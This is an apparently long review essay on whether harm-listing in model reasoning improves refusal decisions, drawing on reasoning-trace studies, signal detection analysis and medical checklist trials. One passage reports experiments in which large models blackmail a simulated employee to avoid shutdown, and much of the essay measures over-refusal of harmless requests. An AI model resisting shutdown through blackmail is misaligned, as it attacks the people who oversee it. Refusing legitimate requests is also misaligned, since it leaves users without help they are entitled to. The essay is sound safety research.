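Ri and colleagues had each model write eight traces per request. They cut each trace off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every shortened version. If q is the share of those eight answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q).

This measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace, and it fell further with later cuts. If one answer in eight differs, the score is 0.44, the lowest score possible without full agreement, so all eight must have agreed in more than half of the cases.

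This shows that answers from the same cut agree with each other, but they could still differ from the answer after the full trace. However, the models' decisions also changed little when the researchers switched reasoning off. They sampled 32 answers to each request with reasoning and 32 without, and the majority decision was the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed, no model did better with reasoning on both harmful and harmless requests. Reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both, and it generally made the other three models comply with more of both. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

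These results cast more doubt on whether a late harm list changes the answer than on whether an early one does. The model usually lists harms at the start of the trace, so it may write much of the list within the first fifth, when the answer can still change.

### When the reasoning changes sides

Reasoning traces often look like real deliberation. A model may write that a request is dangerous, then that the information is public, then that it should be careful after all. Ri and colleagues tested whether these changes of stance affect the answer. They sampled four traces for each of 500 requests, half of them harmful, and had three large commercial models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neutral.

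Depending on the model, 15% to 34% of traces changed sides at least once. For each change, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it, then sampled 100 final answers from each point. If 40 of the answers sampled before a passage about poisoning are refusals and 75 of those sampled after it are, the passage raised the refusal rate by 35 percentage points.

Between 71% and 92% of the changes in the text had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three quarters of these changes came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed.

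Some of those passages could not have shown an effect, because a passage in favour of refusing can't raise a refusal rate that is already 100%. The test also misses small effects. With 100 answers on each side, a rise from 50% to 60% would usually not be statistically significant. The labels are rough too, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences. The share of passages that make some difference is probably higher than measured, but it would have to be much higher for most of the visible deliberation to affect the answer.

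When a passage did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction it argued for 87% to 98% of the time, so models can act on safety reasoning, even if they seldom do. A harm list might work the same way on the minority of requests where the model is undecided, which is where help is most useful.

### Opening sentences that settle the matter

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, attribute a larger role to the reasoning. They collected 1,946 requests, both clearly harmful and borderline, and had four models each write five reasoning traces per request and five answers from each trace. In all four models, fixing the trace removed much of the variation in answers to the same request. If the models had decided before they started reasoning, answers would have varied as much within one trace as across all five. In GPT-OSS-20B, which Ri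 and colleagues also tested, fixing the trace removed almost all the variation.

The two studies are compatible. Ri and colleagues' probe made many mistakes, and a decision can be predictable on most requests but unsettled on others. A trace that ends with "I should refuse" will produce consistent refusals whether or not the earlier reasoning affected the decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore looked more closely at requests where different traces led to opposite outcomes, and restarted the model after each sentence to find where the outcome settled.

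In GPT-OSS-20B, the choice between complying and refusing settled gradually. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it often settled in the first sentence of the trace. For a request about how to commit identity theft, this model complied in nearly all of 15 attempts when the trace opened with trying to figure out how someone might do it, but refused every time when the trace opened with the observation that someone was asking how to do it. A second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs responded similarly to both openings.

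One opening presents the crime as a problem to solve and the other as another person's request, but neither mentions a harm. A harm list may affect a model in the same way, since a list that begins "someone could use this to" is written from an outsider's view from the start. The model might then become more cautious whichever harms it listed.

Ri and colleagues accept that some requests are clear enough for a model to decide at once. They cite two 2026 studies of reasoning problems, by Boppana and colleagues and by Cox and colleagues, in which researchers could often read a model's final answer from its early internal state on easy questions, but much less often on hard ones. If safety decisions follow the same pattern, reasoning should matter most for requests like the parent's, where the danger isn't obvious from the wording.

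### Larger models and honest reasons

The four models in Ri and colleagues' main experiments have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The researchers found the same early separation between refusals and answers in a 32-billion-parameter model, but did not test anything larger.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, three of them with more than 200 billion parameters. In a simulated company like the one in Insider Threat, the models could blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. For each model, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 new continuations from the point just before each sentence. They compared what the model did with and without that sentence's content.

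A model often repeats a deleted point a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer appeared. Statements about self-preservation, such as a declaration that the model's survival comes first, took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had more effect on that choice. So even very large models give reasons that have little effect on their actions. A harm list consists mostly of reasons, but the mitigations that Kim and colleagues add to it resemble a plan.

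The effect of inserted text also depends on its source. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by raising its consequences, ethical concerns or doubts. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail, and the model often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

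This is encouraging for harm listing, because the model writes its own list. It also suggests caution about the methods that Ri and colleagues found weak, such as SafePath and SafeRemind, because the stock phrases they insert might influence a model less than concerns it writes itself.

A trace can influence an answer without being faithful, which is researchers' term for showing what drove the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, along with progressively more of each trace. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, so the traces influenced the model even though they left out the original reason for the error.

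Unfaithful traces seem to be common. *Mind the GAP* cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases. A developer who only wants safer answers can tolerate this, as long as writing the list makes the answers safer. But a developer who reads the lists to learn why a model refuses harmless requests could be misled. For example, the model may have refused because a request contained the word "overdose", even though it wrote a sensible paragraph about dosing errors.

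### Judging a draft instead of imagining harms

A model can also write its answer first and look for harm afterwards. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Answer-Then-Check, in which the model summarises its intended answer in one to five sentences, even if the request is harmful. It then checks the summary against a safety policy and writes either the full answer or a refusal, which is all the user sees.

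Cao and colleagues built about 80,000 training examples in this format. They drafted the harmful answers with a model that had no safety training, because ordinary models refuse to write them. Another model then wrote the check, explaining which rule a draft broke or why it broke none. Harmless requests make up 56% of the data, and most of them imitate the form of a jailbreak, so a model can't succeed by refusing everything that looks like one.

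The table gives harmful compliance averaged over plain requests and seven kinds of attack, and over-refusal averaged over three tests, including XSTest.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful compliance | Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful compliance | Qwen2.5-7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9% | 6.7% | 68.7% | 7.1% |
| Separate safety model checks the finished answer | 21.9% | 7.5% | 24.2% | 7.3% |
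| Fine-tuning on a standard safety dataset | 28.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 8.3% |
| Answer-Then-Check fine-tuning | 9.5% | 5.0% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Answer-Then-Check with reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

Both rates fell. A lower threshold for refusing can't do that alone, so these models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifier that judged harmful compliance also supplied rewards during reinforcement learning, which could make the results in the last row look better than they are. But two other judges also rated 98% to 99.6% of the Llama model's answers as safe.

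Some of the improvement comes from the training data, which included several of the attacks used in the test, rather than from drafting first. When Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on requests from the standard safety dataset, harmful compliance was 24.5%, still well below the 35.1% from ordinary fine-tuning on that dataset. But more than half of the remaining improvement came from adding other attacks.

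The closest test of order compares Answer-Then-Check fine-tuning, which has the model draft an answer first, with deliberative alignment, which has no drafting step. Cao and colleagues built their own version of deliberative alignment because OpenAI hasn't released the original. Under two kinds of attack, harmful compliance averaged 10.0% for deliberative alignment and 6.7% for Answer-Then-Check, a difference of about 20 answers in 626. Over-refusal was 7.6% for deliberative alignment and 7.1% for Answer-Then-Check. Drafting first may help a little, but the two methods' training data could easily differ in other ways. Neither method asks for a harm list, so the comparison can't show whether listing harms works better before or after a draft.

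There are good reasons to expect a difference. Cao and colleagues argue that intent is easier to recognise in a draft answer than in a request, because attackers disguise the request but the answer has to contain the harmful information to be useful to them. A draft also limits what the model has to consider, since it only has to check whether a few sentences about children's doses contain anything dangerous. For the parent's question, the model could classify its draft as ordinary medical advice and stop considering poisoners.

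A draft could also reveal a mistake, such as covering only single doses. Answer-Then-Check isn't designed to catch such mistakes, because it checks for broken rules and a short summary may leave out the relevant detail. Asking the model "how could this particular answer hurt the person reading it?" might work better.

The drawback is that a model may stick to what it has already written, as the Iowa doctors stuck to their diagnoses. Cao and colleagues measured how often the Llama model wrote a harmful draft and then passed it as safe. This never happened with plain harmful requests, but it did with 8.0% of requests under the most successful of three attacks, and 2.4% on average. These are percentages of all requests, so the model passed a larger share of its harmful drafts.

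Reinforcement learning rewarded safe drafts as well as safe answers, and the average safety score of the drafts rose from 0.79 to more than 0.99 out of 1. The model with the best results therefore rarely writes a harmful draft for its check to catch. It seems to have learned to decide earlier, which suggests that deciding early isn't a problem if the model has been trained to decide well.

### Deleting, shuffling and replacing the list

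An experiment could isolate the effect of a harm list by changing only the list. A researcher would take harmful requests and similar-sounding harmless ones, have a model write its own list for each, and sample 100 answers. She would then sample another 100 answers with each of four altered versions of the list.

| What the model has before it answers | What a change in the answers would suggest |
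|---|---|
| The instruction to list harms, but no list | The written list does something that the instruction alone does not |
| The same harms in a different order | The model gives extra weight to the first or last harm |
| A list of similar length from another request | The particular harms matter, and not just the presence of worrying text |
| The same list with its most relevant harm replaced by a trivial one | The model uses that harm |

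If the answer is fixed before the model writes the list, none of these changes should make much difference. If a list works by making the model more cautious in general, a list about stolen credit cards should make it as careful with a question about paracetamol as a list about paracetamol does.

The researcher should measure the content of the answers as well as the refusal rate. Replacing the item about repeated doses might leave the refusal rate at zero but remove the warning from the reply, which would be good evidence that the item had produced the warning. For a model trained to list harms, she should also leave the list blank and see how much of the safety gain remains. Any remaining gain must come from changes that training made to the model.

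Macar and colleagues' results suggest two precautions. A deleted harm may reappear later in the trace, so the researcher has to check that it stays out. Models also often disregard text they didn't write, so she should have the model regenerate its list until the harm is missing or different, rather than paste in a replacement. If she pasted one in and the answer didn't change, that might only be because the model ignored the pasted text.

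Nobody seems to have published this experiment on harm lists. Kim and colleagues compared a bare list with fuller ones, but only for a single request, and Macar and colleagues studied blackmail. The closest match in method is *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which tests a model that labels requests as safe or unsafe after reasoning in internal states instead of words. The researchers replaced those states with states from another example and found that this influenced the label. But the replacements came from correctly labelled examples with the same right answer, so the test can't show how irrelevant reasoning would have affected the label.

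With 200 requests and 100 answers from each of the five versions, the experiment on harm lists would need 100,000 answers and no training.

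## Refusing harmless requests

Listing possible harms first may make a model refuse harmless requests, so it can change the model's answers without making the model better overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, can distinguish between a model getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and a model refusing more readily.

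### Measuring discrimination and threshold

Imagine that each request arouses some level of suspicion in a model, and that the model refuses whenever the suspicion passes a threshold. Harmful requests arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because some harmless requests look alarming and some harmful ones look innocent. If suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, and the two curves are equally wide, then discrimination is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations:

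d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused).

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1 and 2% about −2. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2. So does a model that refuses 50% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. The two models are equally good at telling requests apart, but the one that refuses less has a higher threshold. The usual measure of the threshold is

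c = −½ × [z(share of harmful requests refused) + z(share of harmless requests refused)],

which comes to 0 for the model that refuses more and about 1 for the other. A lower c means that a model is readier to refuse.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these formulas to 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote system prompts (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message) with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. For each priority, they wrote a vague version, an explicit version, and a version that also told the model what to do when unsure.

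The prompts mostly changed the threshold, c. Average c was 0.55 with prompts to answer and 0.30 with prompts to refuse, and it was lower with prompts to refuse in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, a shift of that size would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. More specific instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.44 and then to 0.36, while d′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

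Prompts about checking evidence or asking for clarification had a slightly lower d′ (2.25 and 2.28) than prompts to answer directly (2.46). This doesn't necessarily mean that they made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth score only whether a model refuses, so a model that responds to a harmful request with a clarifying question gets the same score as one that fulfils it.

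None of the prompts asked for a list of harms, and three leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. The statistical comparison also left out models with no system prompt. Wu and colleagues did include that case when they tested a prompt telling Qwen2.5-7B to think about consequences. If every unfulfilled request counts as a refusal, their figures give a d′ of about 0.8 with no safety prompt, 1.3 with a general safety prompt and 1.5 with the consequences prompt. So a prompt can improve discrimination in a small model, although the general safety prompt was enough to produce most of the gain. The threshold also fell steeply, so the model fulfilled fewer harmless requests.

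### Nine safety methods on the same models

Ri and colleagues tested nine safety methods on each of their four models. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. They report only the two rates, so I calculated the d′ and c columns.

| Method | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.43 | 1.34 |
| PSR (pauses the model for regular self-checks) | 86.9% | 6.1% | 0.42 | 1.33 |
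| SafeRemind (inserts reminders in the reasoning) | 80.8% | 11.0% | 0.36 | 1.05 |
| SafePath (opens the reasoning with a safety primer) | 68.2% | 13.5% | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| STAR-1 (trains on reasoning from policies) | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| SafeKey (also trains on the sentence that settles the decision) | 56.3% | 28.0% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| R1-ACT (trains the model to assess harmfulness first) | 57.0% | 37.8% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
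| ThinkSafe (trains on the model's own safe reasoning) | 30.9% | 44.6% | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| RAPO (rewards safety analysis that fits the risk) | 34.7% | 35.0% | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| STAIR (trains on preferred reasoning steps) | 53.8% | 45.3% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

R1-ACT is the closest of the nine to harm listing. It cut harmful compliance by 30 percentage points but raised over-refusal by 32, and d′ fell from 0.43 to 0.13. The trained model refused 43% of harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones, so its refusal is weak evidence that a request was harmful.

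ThinkSafe raised over-refusal even more but also stopped far more harmful answers, and d′ rose to 0.63. RAPO had a larger effect on Olmo-3-7B-Think, cutting harmful compliance from 70.6% to 17.7% and raising over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.9%, while d′ rose from 0.26 to 0.93. If a developer could raise the trained model's threshold for refusing until it again refused only 21.2% of harmless requests, the model would still refuse about 55% of harmful ones, compared with 29% before training.

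A method can therefore improve discrimination and lower the refusal threshold at the same time. Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods generally trade one kind of error for the other, which describes the two rates fairly but hides a real difference between methods. However, some of RAPO's gain may come from familiarity, because it trains partly on prompts from WildJailbreak, which also supplies four fifths of the harmful test prompts.

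With this many prompts, differences in d′ of less than about 0.1 could be due to chance. The formula also assumes that suspicion varies equally among harmful and harmless requests. If it varied 14% more among the harmless ones, ThinkSafe's apparent gain on Qwen3-8B would be entirely a change of threshold. The same would be true of R1-ACT's apparent loss if suspicion varied about 32% more among the harmful ones. RAPO's gain on Olmo is less sensitive to this assumption, since the variation would have to differ by 84% for a change of threshold to explain it.

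Some comparisons don't need the assumption. On Qwen3-8B, RAPO refused fewer harmless requests than R1-ACT (35.0% against 37.8%) and many more harmful ones (65.3% against 43.0%), so it separated the two groups better regardless of the shape of the curves.

Several methods increased both harmful compliance and over-refusal. R1-ACT did so on three of the four models. On GPT-OSS-20B, it raised harmful compliance from 26.5% to 54.6% and over-refusal from 44.9% to 46.7%. RAPO also worsened both rates on GPT-OSS-20B, and the trained model refused 67.5% of harmless requests but only 56.0% of harmful ones. RAPO assumes a different format for the reasoning trace, so Ri and colleagues had to adapt it for this model and for Phi-4-Reasoning, where it also failed. The adaptation may partly explain these failures.

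The R1-ACT result conflicts with that of In and colleagues, who found that their method improved both refusals and helpful answers. One likely reason is that Ri and colleagues used much harder tests. The training data may also have encouraged refusals regardless of how well the model assessed harm. Ri and colleagues describe all 959 examples as harmful instructions followed by early refusals, and about nine in ten are harmful even by the counts that include harmless examples. The result is therefore weak evidence against asking a model to assess harm before it answers.

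Ri and colleagues chose hard tests because several of their models already refuse nearly everything in the standard ones. Their harmful prompts are mostly jailbreaks, and most of their harmless prompts come from collections designed to provoke refusals. These harder prompts greatly lower d′. Without any safety method, Qwen3-8B complied with 11.9% of the requests in AdvBench, an older set of plainly harmful prompts, and refused 1.1% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Those rates give a d′ of about 3.5, compared with 0.43 for the same model on the hard sets. A d′ is therefore informative only when compared with another from the same test.

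### A million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests and 1% of them are harmful. If Qwen3-8B's test results applied to all of them, R1-ACT would prevent 2,990 harmful answers and cause about 315,000 more refusals of harmless requests, or 105 for each harmful answer prevented. ThinkSafe would prevent 5,600 harmful answers and cause about 382,000 more refusals, or 68 for each. SafePath, which only adds a five-word primer to the reasoning, would prevent 1,870 and cause about 74,000, or 40 for each.

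A real service would not see refusals on that scale, because most harmless requests are about things like recipes, spreadsheets and essays, and don't look like those in the tests. If only 2% of harmless requests looked as alarming as the test requests, and the model answered all the rest, R1-ACT would cause about 6,300 extra refusals, or two for each harmful answer prevented. But many real harmful requests would also be cruder than the test prompts, and the untrained model already refuses most crude requests, so R1-ACT would prevent fewer harmful answers.

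The choice of test matters just as much for newer models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) screened six commercial models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of prompts from FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that look toxic. A developer who checked a harm-listing model only on XSTest could easily conclude that it has no problem with over-refusal.

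A low average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals on a few subjects. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Fable 5 also has separate safeguards for dangerous subjects, and when they trigger, an older model can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks in a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the firm's biology and cybersecurity questions.

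Anthropic kept a wide safety margin on cybersecurity for the later Fable 5.1, accepting that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. That may be sensible where a single harmful answer could do great damage, but blocking a parent's question about paracetamol is much harder to justify. A developer who adds harm listing may therefore want to use it only for certain subjects.

### False alarms in medicine

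Most checklist trials, like that of Kämmer and colleagues, include only patients who are ill, so they can't measure false alarms. In a 2022 experiment that did include healthy hearts, 42 first-year trainees in general practice in Rotterdam read nine ECGs: three normal, three with atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm) and three with signs of poor blood supply. A week later they read the same nine again, this time half with a checklist of ECG features and half with one about biases in thinking.

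On the normal ECGs, average accuracy was 64% without a checklist, 73% with the list of features and 68% with the list of biases. Accuracy on the abnormal ECGs rose by similar amounts. None of these changes was statistically significant. Practice may explain them, because no control group read the ECGs twice without a checklist. The results don't suggest that checklists cause false alarms, but with three normal ECGs per trainee, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase.

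The trainees were already cautious before they had a checklist. When they chose the wrong next step for a patient with a normal ECG or atrial fibrillation, it was a referral to a cardiologist more than 90% of the time. Neither checklist changed this noticeably. A referral is also milder than a chatbot's refusal, because a cardiologist will see the patient and can correct the mistake.

In a much larger experiment, checklists made practitioners slower to diagnose a disorder. Cwik, Papen and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, gave 475 German psychotherapists written descriptions of three patients, one with depression, one with an anxiety disorder and one with borderline personality disorder. About half the therapists had checklists. When these therapists clicked on a diagnosis, its official criteria appeared.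 They had to mark each symptom as present or absent, then decide whether the patient met the criteria.

Therapists without checklists were more likely to add a second diagnosis that the patient didn't have. Their odds of doing so, rather than giving only the correct diagnosis, were 2.6 to 5.3 times as high, depending on the patient. But therapists with checklists were much more likely to find no disorder in the patient with severe depression. Their odds of this error were about 20 times as high, with a wide confidence interval of roughly 5 to 100.

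For depression, the checklist reduced false alarms and increased misses, as a higher threshold for diagnosis would. For the other two patients, it reduced false diagnoses without a clear increase in misses, so discrimination may have improved there. A likely explanation is that the patient has to meet each criterion, so every item gives the therapist another chance to reject the diagnosis. Each item on a harm list instead gives the model another reason to refuse.

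This suggests that a developer could have the model list what would have to be true for an answer to be harmful, rather than what harm the answer could do, and then check whether the request shows any sign of it. For the parent's question, the model would have to find some evidence of an intention to poison a child, and there is none. The psychotherapists' results also suggest that a model using this kind of list could miss a harmful request because the request doesn't meet every condition.

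A checklist can also improve detection without an obvious increase in false alarms. *Effect of a labor triage checklist and ultrasound on obstetric referral* describes a programme at three health centres in eastern Uganda. After staff began using the checklist, they identified 60% of women with a maternal or fetal problem, up from 41.1%, and the share of their positive findings that proved correct did not fall. Nearly all the improvement was in fetal problems, where detection rose from 10% to 57.1%.

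When the centres added ultrasound scans, detection rose substantially compared with the period before the checklist, but the share of positive findings that were correct fell from 49.4% to 32.4%. The programme compared successive periods instead of randomly assigned groups, so other changes at the centres may have contributed to both results.

### When only a few false alarms are acceptable

If only 1% of requests are harmful, a false-alarm rate of just 1% could make about half of all refusals mistakes. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps at such low false-alarm rates. Models classified prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, with and without writing out their reasoning first. The models also gave each label a probability, so the researchers could set any threshold for labeling something unsafe.

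For a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to judge safety, reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%, but the model with reasoning wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe examples. At a threshold strict enough to flag at most 1% of safe examples, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe examples with reasoning and 40.0% without it. If 10,000 of a million requests were harmful, both versions would flag up to 9,900 harmless requests at this threshold. The model would catch 1,380 harmful requests with reasoning and 4,000 without it.

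Chegini and colleagues traced the loss to overconfidence. Without reasoning, the model often gave its mistakes middling probabilities, so a stricter threshold could remove them. With reasoning, its probabilities were almost all close to 0% or 100%, even when it was wrong. One user asked for a script for a 60-second video about making money with AI tools. Before reasoning, the model put the probability that this was unsafe at 9%. It then wrote that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, and after reasoning it put the probability at 99%.

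That reasoning is, in effect, a short harm list. The model learned nothing new about the user. It only described something that might go wrong, as did the sentence that led more medical students to recommend a head scan. Chegini and colleagues found the same steady rise in confidence when they averaged over many false alarms. They did not ask for harm lists, though, and choosing a classifier label is simpler than deciding how to answer.

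Their results also show a limitation of d′. The reasoning model was better at its normal threshold and worse at a strict one, which can't happen if a single number captures discrimination. A developer therefore has to measure performance at the false-alarm rate acceptable for the service. Chegini and colleagues recovered most of both advantages by combining the scores with and without reasoning. The equivalent for harm listing would be to have the model judge the request before and after it writes the list, and to use both judgments. That would also keep a list of far-fetched harms from determining the decision by itself.

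### Rewarding useful answers

Training can make a harm list less likely to end in a refusal if it rewards the model for helping. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

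When the reward is the safety score multiplied by the helpfulness score, an answer has to score well on both to earn a high reward. In the paracetamol example, the invented safety scores were 0.90 for an honest answer and 0.99 for a refusal, so the refusal earns the higher reward when only safety counts. If the honest answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 and the refusal 0.1, the rewards become 0.81 and 0.10, and the model learns to answer. Kim and colleagues penalized over-refusal only when a judge considered the prompt safe, whereas multiplying the scores gives the refusal a lower reward even if the prompt is ambiguous.

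Besides answering in full or refusing outright, the model can also give general information without dangerous detail, or decline and suggest something useful. Yuan and colleagues think that training on refusals makes models react too much to apparent intent. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave detailed help with igniting fireworks material from a distance when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

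The researchers trained two models in the same way, except that one received safe-completion training and the other refusal training. The test prompts came from real ChatGPT traffic on illicit behaviour and included harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties.

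The remaining unsafe answers were also less serious. The share that reviewers rated as clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled comparison, and GPT-5's share was half of o3's. Among unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Only the controlled comparison isolates the training method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models.

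Yuan and colleagues measure helpfulness instead of over-refusal, so d′ can't be calculated from their results. But they show that a model can avoid much of the trade-off between the two errors by changing what it includes in an answer. A harm list could be more useful to a model trained this way than to one that can only comply or refuse. If the list names the danger of repeated doses, the model can add a warning about it instead of treating it as a reason to refuse.

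SEAR, the method in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, changes the reward for reasoning as well. Broadly, it scores the reasoning and the answer separately, and encourages the model to explore harmful readings of a request without letting them determine its reply. It rewards helpfulness on harmless requests. This is meant to help the model find the innocent reading of an ambiguous request when there is one. Of these remedies, SEAR is the most similar to harm listing, because the model spends much of its reasoning on what could go wrong.

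The researchers combined how often the model withstood two kinds of automated attack and how often it answered harmless but alarming prompts into one score. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930. It scored 0.892 when, on harmful requests, they rewarded only the safety of its final answers. TARS-7B, an earlier model nearly five times as large, scored 0.909. The score is the quadratic mean of the two rates (the square root of the average of their squares), so a model that refuses everything still gets 0.707. Useful models therefore score between 0.707 and 1, which makes these differences larger than they look. But readers can't tell from the combined score which of the two errors became less common. Nobody seems to have tested the method on a large model.

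Answer-Then-Check, which has a model draft an answer before judging it, changed discrimination more. By the same calculation, its fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's d′ from about 1.5 to 3.0.

### Listing benefits beside the harms

A simpler remedy is to have the model list the benefits of answering as well. *SafetyAnalyst* weighs harms against benefits when it classifies requests, and research on unpacking gives some reason to expect that naming benefits would offset the way naming harms exaggerates risk. But no published experiment seems to have added benefits to a model's harm list and measured both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

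Over-refusal could easily fall in such an experiment just because the list of benefits raised the refusal threshold again. R1-ACT's results on Qwen3-8B show why that wouldn't be enough. Before training, the model refused 6% of harmless requests and 13% of harmful ones. With the trained model's d′ of 0.13, raising the threshold until it again refused only 6% of harmless requests would leave it refusing about 8% of harmful ones.

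Listing benefits would help the model tell harmless requests from harmful ones only if the benefits were more convincing for the harmless ones. That is plausible for the parent's question, where the benefit is that a child gets the right dose. It is less certain for a jailbreak, because the attacker has often supplied a benefit, such as a safety course or research, and the model may copy it into the list. A developer could reduce this problem by telling the model to ignore the user's stated reasons when it lists benefits, but some honest users would then lose the chance to explain why they are asking.

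## When a required list is worth its cost

A developer can let a model list harms only when a request seems risky, or can require a list every time. Leaving it to the model uses less compute, but the model then has to identify a risky request before it has listed any risks. Requiring a list every time avoids that problem, but people who have to fill in a list may do it without thinking. Surgeons have far more experience with required lists than diagnosticians do.

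### Eight hospitals, then a province

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item safety checklist for operating theatres. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards.

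Hospitals around the world soon adopted surgical safety checklists. Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist, which in effect made using one compulsory. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, from three-month periods before and after each hospital started using a checklist.

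| Outcome | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Ontario's small improvements could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which includes a modest benefit but excludes a fall of nearly half like the one in the eight hospitals.

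### Why Ontario gained so little

The first study may have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and the surgical teams knew researchers were following their results, which may have made them more careful. Haynes and colleagues also tracked six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. More than two in five patients still missed at least one step, yet deaths fell by nearly half, so the steps alone probably don't explain the fall. Better teamwork and improvements that would have happened anyway may also have contributed.

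A randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals suggests that the surgical checklist does some good. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues had five surgical specialties start using it in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. The 11.5% covers only operations in which staff completed every part of the checklist, and those may have gone more smoothly anyway. With the other operations included, the drop in complications was 7.5 percentage points rather than 8.4.

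Alternatively, Ontario's staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010. In the Norwegian trial, where staff recorded whether they had completed each part, the figure was 73%. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada. Most said teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said staff marked it complete when it wasn't. One surgeon explained that a nurse who left it blank would have to tell a manager why the operation had gone ahead.

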